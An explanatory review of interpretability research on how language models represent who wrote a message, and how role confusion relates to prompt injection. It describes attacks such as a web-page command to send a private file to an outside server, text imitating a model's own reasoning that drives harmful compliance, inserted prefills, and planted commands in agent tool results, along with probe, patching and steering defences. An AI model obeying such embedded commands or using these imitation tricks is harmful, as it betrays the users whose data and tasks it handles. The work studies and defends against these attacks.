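Style matters less for system messages, which have no single characteristic voice. Ye and colleagues found that the strongest cue for these messages is how early the text appears in the conversation.

The researchers wanted to explain why system prompts lose priority as they get longer, and why moving an instruction from the system message to the user message often makes no difference to what a model does. They took 200 conversations, removed all the tags, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, at token position 100. Untagged text at the beginning had a Systemness close to 100%, and the score then fell almost steadily with position. At position 100, the real system prompt scored about 5%, much the same as the untagged text just before it. When the researchers put the system prompt at the start instead, its Systemness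 still dropped quickly from one token to the next.

The probe could not have learned this from its own training data, where every tag appeared at the same positions. The model presumably learned it because system messages nearly always come first. Position is therefore a good cue in ordinary use, and a system prompt in the middle of a shuffled conversation is an unusual input. The team tested position on only one model and warns that developers train models on system prompts in very different ways.

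Behavioural results for the same model suggest that the system tag still affects which instructions it follows. *How Language Models Choose Sides* gave models two conflicting instructions, either split between the system and user messages or both inside the user message. Compared with the first of two instructions in a user message, gpt-oss-20b followed an instruction in the system message 20 percentage points more often. The increase was 45 points for Gemma-4-31B, while Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction 29 points *less* often. Because the comparison was with the first instruction, order alone is unlikely to explain these gaps. Either the tag affects behaviour in a way that the Systemness probe doesn't measure, or a small difference in represented role is enough to change behaviour.

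The scores partly predict behaviour. Ye and colleagues used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow in 160 prompts where the system and user instructions conflict. The AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.59 for token count and 0.52 with shuffled labels. Gupta and Tembey rebuilt the probes on a Qwen and a Gemma model to compare attack detectors, and Systemness gave AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.82. These signals are useful, but much weaker than one would expect if the represented role determined what a model does.

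### From represented role to obedience

The argument that role confusion causes prompt injection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Role tags and role-like style move a model's activations along the same direction.
2. When tag and style disagree, style has the larger effect.
3. The role that a model represents for a piece of text affects how readily it obeys that text.
4. Text that imitates a trusted role therefore gains some of that role's authority, whatever its tag.

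The probe experiments support the premises about tags and style, at least for user and assistant text in four open models. They don't show whether the represented role affects obedience. Style could change the represented role and separately make the model more compliant, in which case the probe score would predict obedience even though the represented role didn't cause it.

Ye and colleagues tested the link between Userness and obedience by giving gpt-oss-20b a web page to summarize that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the command's wording the same but varied the text around it in 212 ways, some of which implied that the command came from a particular source. They measured the Userness of the command's tokens before the model had written any response. Across 1,000 trials, the model carried out the command 2% of the time in the group with the lowest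 Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

A separate experiment used text that imitated the model's own reasoning, which a model has good reason to trust. In 626 attempts, the model complied with harmful requests 9% of the time when CoTness was lowest and 90% when it was highest. When another model reworded the imitations to keep the argument but remove the resemblance, average CoTness fell from 79% to 29%. Across six models, the attack's average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

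In the web-page experiment, the versions that implied a user had written the command also tended to have the highest Userness. Perhaps the model was responding to that suggestion directly, and Userness merely went along with it. To check, the team fitted a logistic regression that includes both:

log-odds of obeying = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 × U − 0.64 × T

Log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. U is 1 if the surrounding text implied a user, T is 1 if it implied a tool, and both are 0 if it implied the assistant, which is the reference case. In the reference case, a Userness of 0.2 gives log-odds of −0.96, or a predicted obedience rate of 28%, and a Userness of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0.85, or a rate of 70%. The coefficient on Userness is large relative to its standard error of 1.30, so the score predicts obedience even among versions that imply the same source.

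This strong association makes the simplest alternative unlikely. But the 212 versions also differed in formatting and in how conspicuous they made the command, and the regression doesn't control for either difference.

This result is also an association, found in a fairly old and small model. Ye and colleagues reported in June 2026 that leading closed models can mostly resist imitations of their reasoning. They think the models have learned to discount text that doesn't match the style of their own reasoning, rather than to read the tags. If so, these models still identify the source of text by its style, but more strictly.

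### Trying to change the role directly

Changing the represented role without changing any text would directly test its link to obedience. Mogford, who attacks systems professionally to find their weaknesses, tried this with gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card. Mogford first replicated the original paper's main findings, and the effects went in the same direction but were not always the same size. For example, one style effect was about 87% in layer 8 but only about 67% in layer 12, the layer the original paper used.

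Mogford compared the probe to a thermometer, which can detect a fever, though cooling the thermometer won't cure it. To test whether the represented role affects behaviour, Mogford paired each of 16 harmful requests with an imitation of the model's reasoning and with a reworded version of that imitation, then steered the model along the probe's reasoning direction. Steering changed CoTness, the probe's reasoning score, as intended but barely changed the model's behaviour. When CoTness was about 0.93 for both versions, the imitations succeeded 75% of the time and the reworded versions 25%.

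Mogford withdrew the conclusion that this was evidence against role confusion after a positive control also had little effect. The control steered the model along a direction meant to change compliance, calculated as the difference between its states on attacks that succeeded and attacks it refused. Pushing the reworded versions towards compliance lowered their success rate from 25% to 19%, when it should have raised it, and pushing the imitations towards refusal lowered theirs only from 75% to 62%. The null result for the reasoning direction therefore showed very little.

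Probe directions often fail in this way. *How Language Models Choose Sides* compared three standard methods for finding a direction. All three separated the outcomes well, but the directions they gave were very different, with average cosines between 0.02 and 0.30, where 0 is a right angle. The direction with the best separation raised genuine compliance with the system message only from 0.132 to 0.156, while a less accurate direction raised it to 0.530. The choice of layer also matters. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) could read the difference between instructions and data in earlier layers than those where patching it changed a model's choice of tool.

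Mogford then tried patching, replacing the states of an imitation with those of its reworded version at layers 8, 12 and 16. This cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size cut it just as much. Mogford also replaced only the part of the state within the probe's four-dimensional role subspace, amplified enough to have an effect, and an equally amplified random subspace gave the same result. Neither method could answer the question, because steering was too weak and the effects of patching weren't specific to role.

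Two other observations made Mogford lean towards the view that the represented role accompanies success without causing it. About 95% of the difference between the imitations and their reworded versions lies outside the probe's role subspace, and the probe no longer predicted success among texts of the same style.

Neither observation is strong evidence. Rewording a paragraph changes nearly every word in it, so most of the difference should be unrelated to role. The remaining 5% is a lot for four dimensions. The residual stream of gpt-oss-20b has 2,880 dimensions, so a random four-dimensional subspace would contain about 0.14% of the squared difference. If Mogford's figure also refers to squared differences, the role subspace contains roughly 36 times as much as a random one would. Prediction within a style is harder because CoTness varies much less there, which weakens any correlation. The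 sample is also very small. A success rate of 12 in 16 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 93%, so a failure to find a difference between two kinds of patch doesn't show that they have the same effect.

### The instrumental-variable reply

Charles Ye, the paper's first author, accepted much of the criticism in forum comments posted as charlescye. Ye agreed that the probe's directions are "downstream measurements" of the model's role feature, not the feature's causal direction, and said that some promising early steering results had turned out not to be robust. Ye also agreed that the experiment with reworded imitations is hard to interpret, because rewording changes many things at once. But Ye argued that the paper's claim was only that role confusion causes prompt injection, and that this claim did not depend on the model using the probe's direction.

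Ye defends that claim with a method from economics, where researchers often can't manipulate the cause they want to study. They look instead for an *instrumental variable*, something that changes the suspected cause from outside and affects the outcome only through it. In the web-page experiment, the suspected cause is the represented role, the outcome is obedience, and the instrument is the text around the command, which the experimenters chose at random.

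If Userness, a proxy for represented role, rises and falls with obedience, obedience can't be the cause, because the team measured Userness first. But something else could cause both. Ye argues that this common cause would have to vary with the real tags when the content stays the same, since that is all the probe learned to detect. It would also have to influence compliance and respond to text that implies a source. Ye thinks anything realistic that meets these conditions is either role identity or a component of it.

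The argument is a good one, but it depends on the instrument having no other route to obedience. In the simplest case, the instrumental-variable estimate is a ratio:

effect of role on obedience = (change in obedience due to the instrument) / (change in represented role due to the instrument)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that changing the surrounding text raises represented Userness by 0.4 and the obedience rate by 0.4. The ratio of the rise in obedience to the rise in Userness is 1, which is a large effect. But if 0.3 of the rise in obedience occurred because the new text made the command stand out more, represented role contributed only 0.1, and the true ratio is 0.25. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because every version of the text has its own side effects. Ye's conditions for a common cause don't rule out this problem either, because the surrounding text could raise Userness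 and obedience through two different features.

It is also unclear what counts as a component of role. A feature that means "this is an instruction to carry out" would vary with the tags, because models learn to follow user text and not tool text. It would also respond to an implied source and influence compliance. Ye could fairly call it part of the user role, since much of that role's purpose is to carry authority. But it doesn't represent who is speaking. The distinction matters for defences, because a model could learn to identify the source of every passage correctly and still obey a command in a web page if the instruction feature stayed active.

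### Steering from tool text towards user text

A steering study from July 2026 provides the most direct evidence so far. It again used gpt-oss-20b and a similar web-page task, with two versions of a page that differed only in whether the text around the command implied that it came from a user or a tool. To get a steering vector pointing from tool to user, the researchers averaged the layer 11 activations over the command's tokens in each version and subtracted the tool average from the user average. They checked the vector's effect with a role probe at layer 14.

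Adding the vector to the tool version at less than half the usual size of the residual stream brought Userness close to 1. As the researchers increased the strength, the model went from carrying out the command nearly 0% of the time to nearly 80%. Subtracting the vector from the user version brought the rate down to nearly 0%. They ran 50 trials at each strength, and 20 for a random vector, which raised obedience less.

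This intervention overcomes the problem that stopped Mogford, because it changes behaviour a great deal and works in both directions. It also narrows down where the effect happens. The model obeyed even though the steered page still contained the text implying a tool, so changing the representation of the command itself is enough. It is now much harder to argue that none of the middle-layer activity associated with an implied source affects behaviour.

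It is less certain that the vector represents *role*. Because it is a difference of means, it may also reflect formatting or how abruptly the command interrupts the article. The model obeyed the command on one page and almost never on the other, so the vector may also include an early sign of the decision to comply. Adding it to the tool version is close to patching in the command's state from the user version, so we would expect some increase in obedience whatever the vector contains. The rise in Userness doesn't resolve the uncertainty, because a vector that mixes role with other things would raise it too.

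An earlier experiment shows that this worry is realistic. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) built a steering vector from conflicts between system and user instructions to make a model favour the system. The vector made the model follow instructions more strongly whichever role they came from, and some of its effects resembled those of random perturbations. The vector in the July study could similarly be making the command seem more like an instruction without changing who appears to have given it.

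The random vector is also a weak control. A better one would come from two pages that differ in some other way, such as how prominently they display the command. A still more informative test would be to learn the vector from neutral passages under real user and tool tags, as in the training of the role probes, and then apply it to the command. That vector would not encode the command or the model's response to it, so if it raised obedience as much as the original vector, this would be strong evidence that the represented role affects obedience.

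The July study left out the reasoning role because its authors expected a vector built from tags to have little effect where style dominates. The claim that models obey imitated reasoning because they represent it as their own therefore still rests on the correlation with CoTness and the rewording experiment.

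## The model's own messages and everyone else's

An agent that works for hours reads back a long record of user requests, tool results and its own earlier steps, and it must distinguish its own steps from the rest. Li and colleagues divide this ability into two parts. A *self-index* is a difference in a model's activations that marks a message as belonging to the model's own role. *Self-reference* is the model's ability to recognize such a message as its own, for example when asked who wrote it.

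Neither the self-index nor self-reference involves consciousness. Li and colleagues leave subjective experience aside because it has no accepted external test. They compare the self-index to the signal that lets a singing cricket suppress its response to its own chirps, and self-reference to the much rarer ability to recognize oneself in a mirror. An email program that files sent messages separately also keeps track of its user's own messages, so the word "self" in the paper's title suggests more than these tests measure.

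### One text in three messages

Li and colleagues wrote 150 short, neutral descriptions, such as an account of a ledger page with three entries. None contains an instruction, a role name, or the words "I" or "you". They placed each text in an assistant message, a user message and a system message, using each model's own chat template. In the main test, the message containing the text opens the conversation and a user's question follows. In the natural-order version, the user first asks for a short description and the text is the reply. The models wrote none of these texts, so a model's "own message" here means one assigned to the assistant in the conversation.

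The researchers describe the state of a token in role r as a sum:

h(r) ≈ c + [r = assistant] u + ε(r)

The term c covers the content, and ε covers everything else. The bracket equals 1 for the assistant role and 0 otherwise, so the offset u appears only in the model's own messages. If u is large, the assistant version of a text lies far from the user and system versions, which lie close together. The offset can also be present but have no effect on later layers. A layer that reads the state along a direction w picks up w · u from the offset, which is zero if w is at right angles to u.

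The first of three measures is geometric. Let D(X, Y) be the distance between the states of one text in roles X and Y:

R_A = D(U, S) / [(D(A, U) + D(A, S)) / 2]

If the user and system versions are 2 apart and the assistant version is 8 from each, R_A is 0.25, while the ratios for the user and system roles are both 1.6. A layer carries the mark if R_A is lower than both other ratios for at least 80% of the test texts. A model has a self-index if any layer beyond the first third of its depth carries the mark, either on the message's words or at the last token before the reply. This test is fairly lenient, because the assistant version has to stand out consistently but not by much.

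The second measure compares the model's predictions of the next word at each position in the message, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P / Q)

Li and colleagues divide the divergence between the assistant version and an external version by the divergence between the two external versions. The third measure, persistence, is the share of the difference in activations in the first third of a message that remains in the last third.

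All three measures start from the same difference in activations, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. For small differences, the divergence ratio should be roughly 1/R_A², so halving R_A should quadruple it, but across the models it roughly tripled. The second measure still shows that the mark affects the model's predictions when nobody has asked about authorship.

### Which models carry the mark and which recognize their messages

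In Qwen3.8-27B, the assistant version was distinct from the others at all 64 layers in each of the 75 test texts. The difference between the assistant and external versions kept 99% of its size over the course of the message, while the difference between the user and system versions kept 50%. The effect of changing one ordinary word before the text, such as "hospital's" to "school's", kept 39%.

Thirteen of the 25 models had a self-index. To test self-reference, the researchers asked each model whether it, the user or the system had written the message. They counted a model as recognizing its messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either other kind. Seven models passed:

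| Model | "You" for its own messages | "You" for others' messages (the higher rate) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 66% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46% | 3% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 35% | 12% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 17% | 5% |

All of these except the MiMo model reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" an average probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others.

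Every model that recognized its messages carried the mark. Six others carried it without recognizing their messages, and twelve did neither. If the two properties were unrelated, all seven would fall among the thirteen with this probability:

C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) ≈ 0.004

The calculation treats the models as independent, although the seven include two Qwen3.8 models and two gpt-oss models. Counting each pair as one model raises the probability to about 0.014, which is still low.

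The cut-offs turn matters of degree into categories. Moonlight-16B-A3B counts as having neither property. Yet for 136 of the 150 texts, it gave "you" a higher probability in the assistant version, though the average probabilities, 0.66 and 0.59, were too close to pass. It would also count as carrying the mark if the geometric criterion required 70% of texts instead of 80%. So the evidence supports a strong association between the mark and recognition, but a model without a self-index by this definition may still be slightly sensitive to who wrote a message.

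### How much the template contributes

All seven recognizing models use templates that add something to assistant messages besides the role name, usually an empty reasoning block. Li and colleagues removed that block from Qwen3.8-27B's earlier messages, and without reasoning the model's average probability for "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. The mark remained in nine layers, all in the first fifth of the model, which is too early to count as a self-index. With reasoning, the mark remained in many layers, and the model still identified 63% of its messages as its own.

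This weakens the paper's conjecture that the self-index comes from training, perhaps from practice as an agent. The conjecture is based on Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, which have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no self-index. However, the older models' templates also don't add the empty block, and that block clearly accounts for much of the difference in the mode without reasoning.

Formatting can't be the whole explanation. When Li and colleagues hid the two extra tokens in gpt-oss-20b's template from all later positions, the model still identified 61% of its messages as its own, down from 77%. Gemma-4-31B, whose template adds only the role name, recognized its messages in natural order. Models seem to use whichever parts of the template reliably distinguish their turns, and for some models the word "assistant" alone is a weak cue.

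### Removing and installing the mark

To test whether models use the mark, Li and colleagues extended patching along one direction to eight directions per layer. They chose the directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differ most:

h′ = h + B Bᵀ (h_donor − h)

The columns of B are the eight directions, and h_donor is the state of the same token in the other version. *Removal* gives an assistant message the values of the user version, and *installation* does the reverse.

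They ran both edits on six of the seven recognizing models, testing Qwen3.8-27B with and without reasoning. Removal cut the rate of "you" to 7% or less in every case. Installation made every model claim some user messages. It closed 52% to 71% of the gap between user and assistant messages in Qwen3.8-27B and the gpt-oss models, but only 9% in GLM-5.3-Flash. Installing 64 directions raised that to only 21%, so GLM-5.3-Flash's answer must depend on something those directions don't capture.

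Eight random directions had much smaller effects. As a stricter control, the researchers swapped the values of user and system messages, which also differ in role. In the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models, this raised the rate of "you" by at most 10 points. After the edits, the models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers with at least 93% accuracy.

### A game that never asks who wrote a message

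A direction that affects answers to "who wrote this?" might affect only the answers to that question. To test this, Li and colleagues built a number-guessing game in which one player, the setter, picks a secret number. In one message, the writer announces that they are the setter. The model should reply "Go ahead" if this is an assistant message and guess a number if it is a user message. Without edits, the models in the table below always took the correct role.

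The table shows by how many percentage points the edits changed the share of games in which the model acted as setter. Each cell has two figures, one for each version of the system message. The second version adds one sentence about questions unrelated to the game.

| Model | Removal from its own announcement | Installation in the user's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 0, 0 | +5, +25 |
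| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | −41, −4 | 0, 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −53, −36 | +56, +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | not run, −100 | not run, +20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −8, 0 | +52, +66 |

Random directions changed these shares by at most 2 points. No edit shifted a model the wrong way, and each model responded to at least one edit under each version that the researchers ran. This is good evidence that the mark serves more than one purpose.

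Without reasoning, removal stopped Qwen3.8-27B from claiming its own messages but had no effect on its role in the game, so the model must have had another way to tell whose turn was whose. It may have used the role name at the start of the message, which the edits did not change and later tokens could still attend to.

### Where the model reads the mark

Li and colleagues also edited one group of tokens at a time: the message's words, the template tokens that close the message, or the question after it. In the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models, the edits worked mainly at the closing tokens and in layers before the last third. The mark is still present in the last third, but the answer no longer depends on it by then.

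The main edits covered the question as well as the message, so they could have replaced a partly formed answer instead of information about the source. Editing only the closing tokens rules this out, because they come before the question and their states can't contain an answer to it.

Research on refusals has found a similar function in template tokens, the fixed tokens between a user's message and the model's reply. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied these tokens in Gemma, Llama and Mistral chat models in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*. They took internal states from runs with harmless requests and patched them into runs with harmful ones. Patching the template tokens made the models more likely to begin complying than patching the words of the request did.

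These tokens do more than summarize the text before them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the last token of a request with the last template token after it. Activations grouped prompts by whether they were harmful at the end of the request, but by whether the model would refuse them at the template token. Harmful requests that the model accepted were therefore grouped with the harmless ones at the template token.

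Zhao and colleagues confirmed the difference by asking models whether a harmless request could cause harm while steering them along one direction or the other. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The tokens in these refusal studies come just before the reply, while the closing tokens in Li and colleagues' test come before another message. Both sets follow the content, can attend to all of it, and look the same in every conversation. That would make them convenient places for a model to store conclusions about a turn, although none of the three studies tested why models use them. A probe trained only on a message's words, like the role probes described earlier, can miss information that the model stores in the tokens just after those words.

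### Does this contradict the finding about style?

Ye and colleagues found that writing style affects which role a model represents text as having more than tags do, while Li and colleagues found that tags alone can determine whether a model claims a message as its own. Both studies included gpt-oss-20b. In Li and colleagues' authorship test, it never claimed a user or system message. But when Ye and colleagues put user-style text in tool tags, the model's Userness for that text stayed high.

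The two results are compatible because the same tag effect can be decisive when the text's style is neutral and hard to detect when the style is strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state's position on a scale from "user" (negative) to "assistant" (positive) is the sum of a tag effect of ±1 and a style effect of up to ±4. A neutral text has a style effect of 0, so it scores +1 under the assistant tag and −1 under the user tag, and a later layer can separate the two perfectly. A message in a typical user's style has a style effect of −4, so it scores −3 even under the assistant tag and still looks like user text.

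Li and colleagues hold the wording constant, so they can conclude that tags have an effect of their own, but not that the effect would survive a conflicting style. Ye and colleagues test messages whose style conflicts with their tags, and find that style is stronger along their probe's directions when measured on the words of a message. The model might still keep track of the tag elsewhere in the activations or at the closing tokens.

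A joint experiment could settle this. Researchers would write the same facts once in the model's usual style and once in the style of a hurried user, put each version under both tags, and ask the model who wrote it:

| Tag | Style | Answer if the tag decides | Answer if style decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| assistant | the model's | "you" | "you" |
| assistant | a user's | "you" | the user |
| user | the model's | the user | "you" |
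| user | a user's | the user | the user |

Researchers should fit the mark's directions on neutral text, so that the directions don't encode either style, and then measure the mark separately on the words and at the closing tokens. The mark might follow the style on the words but the tag at the closing tokens. If so, patching only the closing tokens from one version into another would show which signal the model uses. This would matter for security, because a model with reliable information about the source at the end of each message could learn to rely on it more.

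### Recognizing text the model actually wrote

The role assigned to a text doesn't always show who wrote it, as in Goffman's distinction between animator and author. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) tested whether the model could recognize its own writing. They put texts by the model and by other writers into its prompt under the same role and asked which ones it had written.

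The model seemed to tell its own writing from that of other AI models mostly by length, since its texts were often longer. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to equal length, it lost most of that ability but could still distinguish its writing from human writing. When it saw one text at a time, its accuracy was between 52% and 66% on four datasets, where guessing gives 50%, and one of the four results was indistinguishable from chance. The base model, which had not been trained as a chat assistant, did no better than chance.

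The chat model probably learned during that training what its replies look like. Since it had trouble telling its own replies from those of other assistants, it may have recognized the general style of assistants more than its own.

Ackerman and Panickssery then built a vector from the average difference between the model's states when it correctly claimed to have written a text and when it correctly denied it. Cheerful, conversational texts activated the vector most, while unpleasant or technical texts had the opposite effect. Steering with the vector at around layer 16 could make the model claim or deny writing almost any text. Removing it from the state just before the answer reduced how often the model claimed authorship from about 50% to under 30%.

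In a more informative test, they added the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged, not at the position where the model answers. This changed the model's judgement, even when it had to choose between texts labelled "1" and "2". The vector therefore can't have worked simply by making the word "me" more likely, and must have changed how the model interpreted the text. But the model doesn't depend heavily on this vector. Removing it from the text's tokens made the model less confident in the correct answer in only 53% to 58% of trials.

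### Replies that someone else inserted

A *prefill* is text in the assistant role that someone other than the model wrote. It can be the start of a message for the model to continue, or a complete earlier reply. Safety researchers use prefills to see how a model would behave after, say, starting to do something harmful, but a model that notices the insertion may behave differently.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected harmless either-or questions, such as indie or blockbuster games, that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted reasoning or replies that favoured the other option. They measured *detection* (whether the model identified the insertion when asked) and *resistance* (whether it moved away from the inserted view).

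Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these prefills, depending on where the researchers inserted them, and never denied writing a reply that was its own. With the most helpful prompting tested, it detected 95% of insertions made in its reasoning. In another test, the researchers replaced assistant turns in ordinary conversations and asked models only to continue them. The models almost never mentioned the change, so a model's failure to mention a prefill is poor evidence that it can't detect one.

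Detecting inserted reasoning and resisting it depend on different cues. Claude models were much better at detecting the reasoning when another model had rephrased it, but rephrasing had no consistent effect on resistance. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's preference; a contradiction multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32. A model can therefore abandon an inserted argument without recognizing that someone else wrote it.

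Some apparent detection of authorship comes from accidents of formatting. In one set of transcripts, Wang and colleagues found that their software had left hidden tags in GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence of who wrote the messages, and removing them changed its answers.

These results make Li and colleagues' authorship question harder to interpret. They score "you" as the right answer for any text in an assistant message, although they wrote every text themselves. A model that judged by style and correctly concluded that it hadn't written the ledger description would fail the test. EXAONE's rate of 17% could therefore mean that it made little use of the tag, or that it doubted it had written the text.

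A third cue is what the model was computing just before the reply. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) prefilled an out-of-place word, "bread", as a Claude model's answer. When asked about it on the next turn, the model described the word as an accident. When Lindsey repeated the conversation but added a vector for "bread" to the activations before the prefilled word, the model described the word as intentional. The word and its tag were the same both times, so neither can explain the difference. The model seems to compare the word with its earlier activations, which later tokens can still access through attention. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

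Such a comparison needs information about a specific concept, which models don't always have when they report on their own states. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) told two large open models that a researcher might inject a thought, then asked whether they noticed one. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B-A22B reported an injection in up to 54% of trials but named the right concept in at most 14%. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple".

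Neither model ever reported an injection when an odd word was prefilled without one, so the reports weren't simply reactions to strange text. But at many layers, the injection made Qwen just as likely to say that a *different* model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. At those layers, a "yes" about itself is little evidence that Qwen detected anything in its own activations.

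## Commands to carry out and text to process

A model that has identified the source of every message still has to work out which words to act on. Suppose a user writes "Shorten this email for me" and pastes in an email asking a colleague to send the March figures by Friday. Both requests have the user role, but the model should shorten the email, not send the figures. Philosophers call this the difference between *use* (giving a command to get something done) and *mention* (talking about the command itself).

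A command in a conversation can be used, meaning the model carries it out, or mentioned, meaning the model processes it as text. Use and mention are frames, so role tags can't determine which one applies. A later message such as "Now do what the email asks" can turn a mention into a use.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, describe the distinction in terms of functions. Instructions determine which function the model computes, and data is the input to that function:

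reply = f(data), where the instructions determine f

If the instruction is to shorten an email, the model should return a shorter email, whatever the email asks for. A prompt injection succeeds when something in the text being processed changes the task the model carries out.

### The same words as a command and as a note

A direct way to look for this distinction inside a model is to keep a passage fixed and change only its function. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, wrote several prompts around each passage so that it could serve as an instruction, as evidence or as a distraction. A linear probe could tell these functions apart, even when the wording of the surrounding prompt changed.

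Yu and colleagues also controlled for quotation marks, an obvious clue that a probe might learn instead:

| Function of the sentence | Plain | Quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Command to carry out | Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76. | Execute this request: "Calculate 24 plus 76." |
| Text to process | Summarize this note: Calculate 24 plus 76. | Summarize this note: "Calculate 24 plus 76." |

Each model received 1,440 prompts, which combined 60 sentences, six families of paraphrases, two functions and two formats. Every prompt was a single user message. The experiment compared a logistic probe, trained on the last token before the reply, with a classifier that used only seven surface features, such as length, position and amount of punctuation.

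| How training and test prompts differed | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Surface features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences | 0.962 | 0.955 | 0.534 |
| New family of paraphrases | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.521 |
| Link between function and format reversed | 0.924 | 0.918 | 0.508 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.501 | 0.498 | 0.499 |

The figures are AUROCs. The probes passed the reversal test in the third row, so they were clearly not relying on quotation marks.

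The surface classifier is a weak baseline because its input doesn't include words, so it can't rely on the difference between "execute" and "summarize". Testing the probes on a held-out family of paraphrases is a better check on whether they depend on that wording, and they passed. But the probes may be detecting which task the model is about to do rather than how it treats the embedded sentence. This design can't distinguish the two, since each prompt contains only one sentence and one task. To separate them, researchers could ask the model to carry out one sentence and summarize another in the same prompt, then apply the probes to the words of each sentence.

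There is some evidence that the information is also present at the command's own words. In simulated attacks, with a command planted in text the model was reading, a probe on those words reached an AUROC of 0.842 in Qwen and 0.835 in Llama, compared with about 0.50 at random tokens.

### Patching a tool choice

Yu and colleagues next tested whether changing this signal changes what a model does. At each layer, they took the direction d from the mean activation for text to process to the mean activation for commands. They applied d in a separate task, where Qwen-2.5-7B had to answer a request by naming one of two tools.

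The experiment used 100 pairs of requests, each with a donor and a recipient. In one pair, the donor was "Show me the weather in Reykjavik now" and the recipient was "Could you compute 24 plus 76?" At the last token before the reply, the donor's state was patched into the recipient's run in three ways: the whole state, only the part along the direction d, and everything except that part.

The table shows how often each patch switched the choice from the calculator to the weather tool.

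| Layer | Whole state | Only the part along d | Everything except that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

Well before layer 18, probes can distinguish commands from text to process. Yu and colleagues therefore describe a gap between the layers where the distinction is readable and the layers where changing it affects the model's choice.

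These pairs are a poor test of that claim, because both prompts in a pair are commands to carry out. If d represented only the difference between commands and text to process, the donor and the recipient would have almost the same projection onto it, and patching along d would change almost nothing. Instead, at layers 18 to 22, it produced more than 80% of the shift in tool preference produced by patching the whole state. So d must also contain much of the information about which tool to call.

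The way Yu and colleagues fitted d could explain this. In their prompts, a command led to one kind of reply and a note led to a summary, so the average difference at the last token would include whatever the model represents about its next action. The illusion described by Makelov and colleagues, where a patch works through a pathway the model wasn't using, is less likely here. Patching the whole activation had no such effect in their example, but here it has a larger effect than patching only the part along d.

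The zeros at layers 8 to 16 don't show that d is inactive there, because replacing the whole state did nothing either. Both prompts end with the same template tokens, and at those layers the last token's state probably doesn't yet contain the information about which tool to use. The gap may therefore arise because the information that there is a command to carry out reaches the last token earlier than the information that the command needs the weather tool. The threshold is also less sharp in a harder version of the task with six tools, where whole-state patches already changed 25.6% of choices at layer 16.

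Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs don't isolate the distinction, and that patching can't show how an unmodified model uses the direction. A cleaner experiment would use the same sentence as a command in one prompt and as a note in the other, then test whether patching along d makes the model calculate instead of summarize.

### Edits that work in one channel and fail in another

A second set of experiments comes closer to this, because the outcome is whether the model obeys a planted command. Yu and colleagues edited the state only when its projection onto d was higher than the average μ for harmless prompts:

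h′ = h − λ · max(0, d · h − μ) · d

With λ = 1, the edit moves the projection to μ. They used λ = 32, which moves it 32 times as far, so a projection that starts 0.5 above μ ends up 15.5 below it.

This edit, applied at layer 24, cut the attack success rate in Qwen-2.5-7B from 46% to 26% on their own prompts, which had commands planted in a tool's output. Accuracy on harmless tasks stayed at 100%. This is better evidence than the tool-choice patches gave that something along d affects whether a model follows embedded commands. However, d still mixes that distinction with information about the next action.

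The same direction had almost no effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office work and some tool results contain planted commands. In the Slack tasks, attacks succeeded 34.6% of the time without an edit, 33.8% with d and 34.2% with a random direction. A new direction, fitted to the difference between Slack runs where the model followed the planted commands and runs where it didn't, lowered the rate to 21.2%.

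Yu and colleagues then compared directions from three *channels*, or sources of external text: tool outputs in their own prompts, Slack tasks in AgentDojo, and an agent's stored memory. Each direction had a much larger effect in its own channel than in the others. In their own channels, the tool-output direction cut attack success from 85.2% to 15.4%, the Slack direction from 33.3% to 21.8%, and the memory direction from 62.4% to 18.5%.

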